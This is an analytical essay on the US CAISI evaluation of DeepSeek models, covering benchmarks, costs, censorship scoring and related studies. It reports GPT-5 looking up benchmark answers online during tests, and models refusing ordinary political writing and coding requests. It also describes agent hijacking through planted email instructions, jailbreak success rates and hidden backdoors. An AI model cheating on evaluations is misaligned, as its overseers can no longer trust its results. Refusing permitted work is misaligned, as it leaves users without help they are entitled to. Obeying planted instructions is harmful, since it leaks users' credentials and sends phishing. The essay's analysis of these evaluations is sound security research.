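People disagreed about how much the new name meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The mandate partly supports both views, since CAISI kept its tests for biological and cyber risk and gained a second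 set of duties concerning adversaries.

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July made those duties more specific. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI should study Chinese frontier models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This instruction is in a chapter on free speech, just after one for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the two instructions as related efforts.

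A later chapter, on international security, repeats the June wording about adversaries' systems and backdoors, and extends it to the use of those systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It also says that because America leads, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If so, someone worried about dangerous capabilities should test American models first. The reason to test Chinese models separately would be to find problems that come from their origin, such as a backdoor or a political slant.

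### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested the original R1 from January 2025, the May update R1-0528, and V3.1, which was released in August and was DeepSeek's best model at the time. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, gpt-oss and the cheaper GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. Of these, gpt-oss is the most useful comparison because it is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models.

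The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that 13 of them measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The release reports no test of whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

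Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' own interfaces. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret, but CAISI could do it with DeepSeek's models. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's app.

### Performance and cost

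In December 2025, CAISI republished scores for eight of the benchmarks in its evaluation of a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table covers five of the models and gives the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
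| Cybench | Hacking-competition puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult general-knowledge questions | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
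| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Practice problems in the style of the AIME | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

In its press release, NIST said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cyber. That figure is a relative difference, at the low end of the range. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On each of the two cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. The models scored nearly the same on general knowledge.

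"The best U.S. model" means whichever American model did best on a given benchmark. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. Opus 4 beat V3.1 on five but lost on graduate science and both sets of mathematics problems. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on everything except the two cyber benchmarks. NIST's summary that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models" in performance is therefore true of GPT-5 but mostly false of gpt-oss. An agency that wanted a downloadable model to fix software on its own servers would have done better with V3.1 than with gpt-oss.

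The evaluation treats low scores as shortcomings, which is awkward for the cyber benchmarks because a model that can exploit more web applications is more useful to criminals as well as to security teams. If the concern is dangerous capability, GPT-5 and Opus 4 were the more dangerous models on these two benchmarks, and DeepSeek's lower scores count in its favour.

Cheating may also explain a little of GPT-5's lead on Cybench. When CAISI searched records of its own tests for unintended solutions, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up an answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5 had attempted each of Cybench's 40 tasks only once, removing three successes would lower its score by 7.5 points, to 66%, still far above V3.1's 40%.

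NIST found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Ticong, CAISI counted retries and calls to outside tools, so it compared the cost of finished work and not just the price of a token. That seems the right method, because a model with low token prices may still be expensive to use if it needs three attempts at a task. The security news site iHLS adds that CAISI compared costs between models in the same performance tier.

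The 35% figure compares only one pair of models at the prices their makers charged. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC points out that it leaves out people who run DeepSeek's weights on computers they pay for themselves, without paying DeepSeek. The figure also predates a DeepSeek price cut of more than 50%. If a task cost $100 with V3.1, it cost about $65 with GPT-5-mini. Halving DeepSeek's price would reduce its cost to $50, which is 23% less than GPT-5-mini. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026, it found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 comparison was probably accurate for the few weeks it described, but prices in this market change often.

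### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI's most serious findings concerned AI agents that read email, browse the web or write code for someone. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain instructions to forward the person's login codes to a stranger. A hijacked agent forwards the codes instead of just summarising the message.

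CAISI staged such attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and leaked users' login details. NIST said that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models.

The press release doesn't give the two rates behind that ratio, so readers can't tell how often the models obeyed malicious instructions. The rates could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. Press accounts of the full report give rates for particular attacks. Ticong says that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading American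 model in none. These figures can't be used to check NIST's ratio, because they are for different DeepSeek models, but they show that the attacks often worked.

A rate of 4% is not very reassuring either, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with a 4% success rate has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 56% chance in 20. At a 37% rate, the chance is already 90% after five. Users of the American models have more time to notice an attack, but a persistent attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding.

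The rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. CAISI had found this earlier when testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model. Known hijacking attacks succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks designed specifically for the model succeeded 81% of the time. Developers train their models against public attacks, so a test with familiar attacks partly measures how well a company has kept up with them. The ratio of 12 could be quite different with other attacks, although rates of 37% and 48% would be poor regardless of how other models performed.

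NIST reported that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for American models on requests that included help with phishing and malware, and says the jailbreak prompts were public. An attacker would therefore have needed no special skill to get DeepSeek's models to comply.

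The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a hijacking. Anyone can download R1-0528, and a criminal who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the refusals. CAISI (2026) made a similar point about all open-weight models, which include gpt-oss, in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. So the weakness shown by the 94% does little to help a determined criminal, but it's a problem for, for example, a shop that uses the model for customer-service chat and doesn't want it explaining how to write a virus.

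### What else could explain the gap

GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so outsiders can test them only through their makers' services, where the companies can add filters around the model. CAISI could test DeepSeek's open weights without those filters. Some of the difference between 94% and 8% might therefore come from comparing an open model with closed ones, rather than from the models' nationality.

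The American open-weight model, gpt-oss, helps to check whether openness explains the gap. NIST's release doesn't give a separate jailbreak rate for it. But if the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. That would be a much better result than R1-0528's, and openness could not then account for most of the gap. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the release gives no evidence either way. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures.

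SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* covers the Cisco test in which R1 failed to block any harmful prompts. Cisco had also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an older American open-weight model, and the attacks succeeded 96% of the time, so a buyer who chose it over R1 for its safeguards would have gained almost nothing.

Differences in age only partly explain the results. The original R1 was months older than any of the American models in CAISI's evaluation, so comparing it with them is unfair, especially on capability. V3.1, released seven months after R1, solved more than twice as many of the software tasks. But DeepSeek released R1-0528 within a week of Opus 4, and V3.1 in the same month as GPT-5. Although V3.1 was newer and more capable than R1-0528, it was less secure, and NIST identified R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model.

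How much work each company put into safeguards probably best explains the gap between them. Hartford, who defends DeepSeek, accepts that its models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. Other Chinese developers have since reported or achieved better results. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 and claimed that their version blocked nearly all common threats. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

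A developer's country could still influence how much of this work it does. Chinese regulators require companies to control political content, and a company with limited staff might concentrate on that and neglect phishing. In that case, origin would give a buyer some idea of what to expect from an untested model. Once CAISI has measured how often attacks on a particular model succeed, that measurement is a better guide than the developer's country.

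The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a similar gap in capability without referring to nationality. In July 2026 it compared open-weight models with the most advanced models on cyber tasks and found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, using different tests, estimated the gap between the most advanced American and Chinese models at about eight months.

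Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap can be accurately described as one between open and closed models or as one between China and the United States. The two descriptions lead to different policies. If the important gap is between open and closed models, governments should expect everyone, including criminals, to have today's best capabilities within months. If the important gap is between countries, governments may conclude that they should protect the American lead and keep Chinese models out.

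### The report's caveats and Lutnick's statement

CAISI's full report made more careful claims than the politicians who promoted it. According to MeriTalk, the report said that it was not endorsing any model or claiming that one was superior, and that its evaluations were "known to have methodological limitations". It called its findings a preliminary snapshot.

Lutnick's statement in the press release had none of this caution. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

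CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from France, Canada or South Korea, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. A low score on a mathematics benchmark also doesn't make a model dangerous to rely on. The hijacking results do support a warning about danger, but they reflect a technical weakness that a developer can reduce with more training. The main nontechnical finding is that DeepSeek's models repeated more inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives than the American models did.

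NIST's wording fell between the report's and the secretary's. It said that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship "may pose" risks to developers, consumers and national security. It also said that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, but reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Both can be true, since DeepSeek started the year with few users. But DeepSeek was not obviously behind among models that anyone can download. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, which was about 25% more than the American open-weight model had received in its first month.

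Secretary Lutnick's language spread more widely than the caveats. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report, although in NIST's announcement it comes from Lutnick. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood connected the evaluation to his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The case for the bill had depended mainly on where DeepSeek's app sends data, which CAISI's tests of the weights did not examine.

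### The dispute over backdoors

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with refusals removed, wrote the angriest response. He called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and stressed that it contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or spying in DeepSeek's weights. He accused NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app with the downloaded weights. He wrote that readers could run the model while monitoring their network connection to confirm that the weights send nothing out.

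He is right that CAISI reported no backdoor, which matters because its mandate had mentioned backdoors. But none of the results in NIST's announcement came from a search for one. If a model misbehaves only when given a secret phrase, a tester could run all 19 benchmarks without finding out. The evaluation is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek planted a backdoor, and only weak evidence that it didn't.

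Hartford's complaint about blurring apps with downloaded models is fairer as a criticism of Lutnick than of CAISI. The secretary warned against relying on foreign AI and did not distinguish between the two. CAISI's testers did separate them if, as Ticong reports, they ran the weights themselves.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral's. Llama would have been useful to include, given how badly it did in Cisco's test. But CAISI did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford mentions elsewhere in his essay.

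His objection to private benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results, and CAISI's duty to promote American AI makes such checks more important. Outsiders can check the results of the public benchmarks. CAISI took further precautions in its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro. It committed in advance to a set of benchmarks, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to make sure it had set the model up properly.

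A model can put its users at risk without spying on them, and this is the best reply to Hartford. People who use a model as an agent connect it to software that can send data out, such as an email account or a web browser. If someone hijacks the agent, the user's data can leave through those tools. CAISI later described this danger as an attacker inserting instructions into data that the agent reads. The attacker could be an American with no connection to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek might not want the attack to happen.

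Hartford calls such weaknesses "engineering challenges" and recommends adding a second model to filter inputs and outputs. Filters can help, as can limiting what an agent is allowed to do without asking. But a hospital or small business that downloads a free model may not know it needs these protections, and CAISI's rates are a good reason to find out before connecting the model to its email. The same would be true of an American model that gave up login codes in 37% of tests. A federal agency could set a maximum hijacking rate for every agent it buys, whatever country the model comes from.

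## Tests for censorship and Communist Party narratives

NIST also announced that, in the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Chinese law regulates what developers' models may say about China, so a developer's country should help predict how its model answers questions on that subject. How much this matters to a user depends on how often the model gives such answers and whether a downloaded copy also gives them.

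### How Chinese rules reach a model's answers

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The rules also give the authorities access to training data and model weights, according to Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a study for the Washington research institute CNAS. Developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public.

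A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. It required developers to keep one list of questions that their model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and at most 5% of those on the second. The second list included questions about China's political system and history, so the model had to discuss those subjects in an acceptable way rather than refuse all questions about China.

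The 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company that served only foreigners could ignore them. But DeepSeek also serves Chinese users, and training a separate model for everyone else would cost more.

Political control can affect a model through its training text, even if no one at the company intends it. A language model learns to predict its training text, so if most of the Chinese-language pages about Xinjiang come from state media, the model will tend to write about Xinjiang as state media do.

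The company can also shape answers later, when it retrains the model on selected replies and rewards the ones it prefers. In the first version of their R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that safety training at this stage had made R1 refuse certain questions on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. R1 scored about 64%, and they said it would have scored over 70% without that training. They didn't say which questions it refused, though Chinese politics is an obvious guess.

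The hosted service also has the automatic filter that the House committee described. Users of DeepSeek's app have seen R1 reason through a sensitive question, then seen the whole passage replaced by a message that the subject is beyond its scope.

DeepSeek's filter runs on the company's servers, so people who download the model avoid the filter but still get the effects of training. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Promptfoo, the company behind the House committee's 85% figure, as saying that Party policy was "reflected even in the open-source model". Ticong makes the same point about CAISI's results, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Tests of hosted chatbots can't separate the effects of a filter from those of training. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo,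 who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. None gave any information about him, but a filter could have blocked answers that the models were able to give.

### How CAISI scored the answers

CAISI asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models answered in their own words, in English and in Chinese. Open-ended answers suit the subject better than multiple choice because a model can slant an answer through what it emphasises or leaves out.

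CAISI attached "narrative flags" to the questions, marking claims that the Party promotes and that an answer might repeat. Grading consists of checking each answer against the flags for its question. In December 2025, CAISI defined a model's CCP alignment score as the average share of talking points that the model agrees with.

As an invented example, suppose a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests has four flags: that foreign powers organised them, that the army showed restraint, that hardly any civilians died, and that the crackdown made China's later growth possible. An answer that accepts only the last claim scores 25%. If the model's answer to the next question accepts none of the flagged claims, its average over the two is 12.5%.

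By this definition, a refusal to discuss a topic such as Tiananmen should score zero, because it doesn't express agreement with any Party narrative. CAISI calls models with high scores "censored", but the score mainly measures propaganda. A model could refuse all 190 questions and appear uncensored, unless some of the flags cover omissions.

The grader also has to tell whether an answer endorses a claim or only reports it. "Beijing says Taiwan has always been part of China" accurately reports Beijing's position, and a fair answer about Taiwan might well include it. Some Party talking points are true, such as the claim that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have left poverty since 1978. NIST said the narratives it counted were inaccurate and misleading, so someone had to separate the false claims from the true ones. Its announcement doesn't explain who did this or how the graders treated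 borderline answers.

### What "four times as many" means

The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, some of which Ticong reports. V3.1's responses agreed with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% of the time in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

| V3.1's answers | V3.1's rate | Ratio if US rate is 3% | Ratio if US rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
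| English | 5% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 12% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the two | 8.5% | 2.8 | 4.3 |

NIST's figure of "four times" fits V3.1's Chinese answers and could fit the average of both languages, but it is too high for English. The figure covers all three DeepSeek models. If the American models averaged 2.5%, the DeepSeek models would need to average 10% to give a ratio of four. V3.1 averages 8.5%, so the two versions of R1 would have to average just under 11%. That is quite believable, since CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

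For an American who uses V3.1 in English, the more useful figure is the difference of two or three percentage points, though even that is uncertain with only 190 questions. If each question produced a simple yes or no, a score of 5% would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so chance could account for much of the English gap. The Chinese gap of nine points or more is too big to be mostly chance. The true margins of error are probably narrower, because a question can have several flags and every model answered the same set.

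Axios reported the finding as four times as many inaccurate and misleading "responses", but NIST had counted narratives. One answer can contain several narratives, so the two counts may differ. On questions chosen for their sensitivity, V3.1 agreed with about one talking point in 20 in English and one in eight in Chinese. Readers who see only the fourfold ratio may think the model repeats propaganda most of the time.

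### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI repeated the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in the other two languages. Its rate in Chinese was about the same as R1-0528's.

CAISI warned against comparing Kimi's 26% with V3.1's 12%, because it had expanded both the questions and the flags since September. If a model averaged 12% on the first 190 questions and 40% on another 190 that were more pointed, its overall score would rise to 26% even though the model hadn't changed. (CAISI didn't say how many questions it added.) Only scores from the same version of the test are comparable, such as those of Kimi and R1-0528 in December.

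Kimi follows the Party's line mostly in Chinese, which fits a company that is obeying domestic rules and training on Chinese text that the state has already controlled. If Moonshot had trained Kimi to win over foreigners, it would presumably have put most of the effort into English, Spanish and Arabic. This doesn't rule out an attempt at foreign influence, but compliance at home is the simpler explanation.

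Some American critics of Chinese AI have claimed more than these results support. An article in Just Security said CAISI had found that each new Chinese model was more aligned with the Party, in English as well as Mandarin, and Remler also wrote that alignment was deepening with each model. But CAISI found that neither V3.1 (August 2025) nor Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) was more censored than R1-0528 (May 2025). There is little later evidence. CAISI (2026) published no narrative score for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

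### Refusals and reasoning in R1

Researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive, on subjects such as Covid-19, the economy and media censorship. ChinaFile reports that R1 stopped without giving any answer to fewer than 2% of them. Webster's figure of 85% is much higher partly because he also counted stock official statements as censorship.

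The team was more worried about answers that looked normal. R1 displays its reasoning, so the researchers could compare it with the final answer. In over 11% of cases, the answer didn't match the reasoning or the question. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, described replies that might not address the question "and might be pure propaganda".

China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, asked R1 about Tan Zuoren, an activist whom the authorities jailed after he tried to publicise how many children died in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. In its reasoning, R1 gave an official figure of about 5,000 and wrote that international groups thought the true number was much higher. It then appeared to withhold the number, citing a requirement in Chinese law to avoid "inaccurate or unsubstantiated" information. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its answer,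 but here it at least shows that R1 could produce facts that it didn't give the user.

China Media Project argues that testers who look only for refusals misunderstand Chinese propaganda. Since 1989 the Party has spoken of "guiding public opinion", which includes promoting some facts and burying others as well as removing unwelcome ones. The group's researchers got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow in an answer about China's international reputation. These included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding anything negative or critical. An answer that followed them could mislead even if every sentence were accurate, and a test for false claims would miss this.

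DeepSeek's answers also vary a good deal. In late January 2025 the rating company NewsGuard published a test in which R1 repeated official claims. The Internet Governance Project (2025) had questioned DeepSeek the same week and got answers that contradicted Beijing's position on several sensitive topics, including a description of Xi Jinping as a dictator. The author found the difference puzzling, but the wording and order of questions may explain it, since a model that gives the official line to a blunt question may drop it later in a conversation. A screenshot of one exchange, flattering or damning, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

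### Effects beyond Chinese politics

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, argues that political censorship changes what a model learns from, so it can cause errors on subjects unrelated to politics. She told ChinaFile that it is short-sighted for businesses to ignore the slant on the assumption that it affects only questions about China.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the best-known evidence for this in November 2025. Its researchers asked R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. They used the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results. Without such details, about 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual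 movement that Beijing bans, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning. The Western models that CrowdStrike tested nearly always wrote the code.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party's line might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this had carried over into its code. It did not claim that DeepSeek had planned the effect. The explanation is a guess, and the Tibet result is likely to be exaggerated because it was one of the larger effects among the many phrases tested. Still, an extra eight insecure programs in every 100 would matter far more to a Tibetan charity than a bad answer about 1989, and questions about history would not reveal the problem.

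Questions about other countries can also prompt Chinese models to state official Chinese positions. CEIAS, a Central European institute, asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China for *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Some Chinese models recited China's own positions instead of discussing the country in question, and some answers never mentioned that country. CEPA, a research institute that works on Europe, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, when asked about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added unprompted that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue.

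CEPA also covers an audit by the group Policy Genome, which put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens. As in CAISI's results for Kimi, the language of the question made a large difference, but here the propaganda came from the Russian government, to which DeepSeek isn't accountable.

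CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* examined whether AI models' foreign-policy advice differed by national origin. Its researchers gave DeepSeek's V3 more than 400 hypothetical international crises and recorded how aggressive its recommendations were. V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude, which CSIS linked to a "troubling tendency" in other Chinese models, naming Alibaba's Qwen2. But Google's Gemini and the smallest of Meta's Llama models gave advice much like V3's in the same test, so the results did not divide by country of origin. Every model also recommended more hawkish policies to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China.

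### Taking the censorship out

R1 1776, which Perplexity released in February 2025, was the first prominent attempt to remove R1's censorship. The company said that experts had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and that it used these topics to build a set of about 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained R1 further on factual answers to the prompts. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions as fully as comparable Western models and reasoned as well as the original R1. Perplexity had made both the model and the test, but it published the model's weights, so others could check its results.

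Later in 2025, Can Rager and colleagues at Northeastern University tested a smaller version of the retrained model. The full-precision model answered freely, but when they compressed its weights to save memory, some refusals in line with Party policy came back. Retraining had apparently hidden part of the behaviour without removing it. Many people run compressed models because they fit on cheaper machines, so a developer should test the version customers will use.

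Distillation can also remove censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled DeepSeek's V4 Flash into a smaller model. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and models from four American companies judged the answers. V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. The distilled model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

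CTGT found no sign that censorship had passed to the new model through training data on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Earlier experiments had found the effect mainly when both models began from the same base, so a company that starts from DeepSeek's own weights may get a different result. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. It also builds distilled models for banks, though it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models.

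Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which studies foreign influence campaigns, reached a less hopeful conclusion. Its tests, described in *Guided Intelligence*, consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance. This finding is compatible with Perplexity's results, because Perplexity spent money specifically on removing censorship, while a developer who adapts a model to answer questions about parcels has no reason to check its answers about Taiwan. Refusals are also easier to spot, and so to train away, than a tendency to omit information.

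Albergotti points out that this is only partly reassuring, since people can strip out safeguards against hacking just as easily.

### American models and Chinese state media

The American models in CAISI's test also agreed with 2% to 3% of the Party's talking points. Some of that may be grading error, but a study in *Nature* suggests another cause. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the researchers searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for Chinese state media and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents. Several Claude and GPT models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, so their training data probably included the material.

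The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's opinions by further training Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data contained little or none of it, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave the more pro-Beijing answer almost 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

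The researchers couldn't retrain the closed models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages can't be compared with CAISI's scores, because the more favourable of two answers may contain nothing false. Still, the gap between languages appears in models from Californian companies that had no duty to please Beijing.

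The second study Osmonbekov describes measured refusals. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models, mostly American but including DeepSeek's. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with strict speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of those involving five freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws applies.

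Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and in one refusal it wrote that such criticism could be illegal in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests about Xi, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests about any country. Five attempts per leader is a small sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On this test, knowing which model someone was using would have been more useful than knowing where its developer was based.

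Wang rejects the idea that the two countries' restrictions are equivalent. She says American ones usually aim at safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, while the Chinese state imposes its own and allows no appeal. This is a strong argument about who is to blame, and it also affects whether the restrictions can change. Anthropic can respond if users complain that Claude won't mock Xi, but DeepSeek can't lawfully offer Chinese users a model that discusses Tiananmen freely. For now, though, both models refuse to write the flyer.

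### Influence at scale or a defect of accuracy

Those who see a security risk are concerned about the effect on millions of users. Remler argues that widespread adoption embeds Party ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CTGT's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that US officials worry less about a chatbot refusing to discuss Tiananmen than about heavy use of Chinese models slowly moving American society towards Beijing's worldview. Zhou adds that people tend to treat chatbots as authorities and may not know that a model was trained on propaganda.

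As a rough illustration, suppose that one English question in 200 touches on a subject like CAISI's, and that V3.1 repeats a false claim on those questions 2.5 percentage points more often than an American model. V3.1 would then make one extra false claim in every 8,000 questions. An individual user might never notice this, but a service that handled 100 million questions a day would produce 12,500 extra false claims daily. Neither CAISI's test nor the academic ones measured what users believed afterwards.

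Evaluators could instead treat a Party narrative in an answer as a factual error, and test every country's models for such errors. Carl Franzen of VentureBeat told ChinaFile that companies mostly use these models for questions like "Where is my order?", where the slant hardly matters. Slant is a serious concern for a newspaper or a foreign ministry, especially one that works in Chinese. Given the *Nature* results, such a buyer would be unwise to assume that an American model is free of Party narratives.

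The evidence fits the second view better for now. The measured effect in English is small, it varies by language more than a deliberate campaign would suggest, and developers can remove at least some of it. The security argument is stronger when a government can't see the slant, as when an answer is accurate but leaves out the death toll, and it would be stronger still if Chinese models supplied most of the world's answers. Chinese law also gives officials a way to ask for more slant, and American tests can't rule out that they will.

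CAISI's test can't settle the matter because it covered only one party's narratives. A general test would cover the claims of many governments, including Washington's, and would be run on every model in several languages. If Chinese models still did worse overall, their origin would be a useful warning to buyers who had no scores for a particular model.

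## Tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, from R1 to Kimi K3

A model's answers about Tiananmen are very weak evidence of whether it could help someone grow a pathogen or break into a company's network. Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers began testing whether it would help people cause serious harm. By July 2026 the American and British governments were jointly testing how well a Chinese model could carry out a cyberattack. The Chinese models were mostly less capable than the best American ones, but they refused harmful requests less often, and anyone could download them.

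### Tests of R1 in early 2025

Anthropic runs national security tests on its own models and on its competitors'. One checks whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. On 5 February 2025 Amodei told *ChinaTalk* (Schneider, 2025) that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, and that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing the information.

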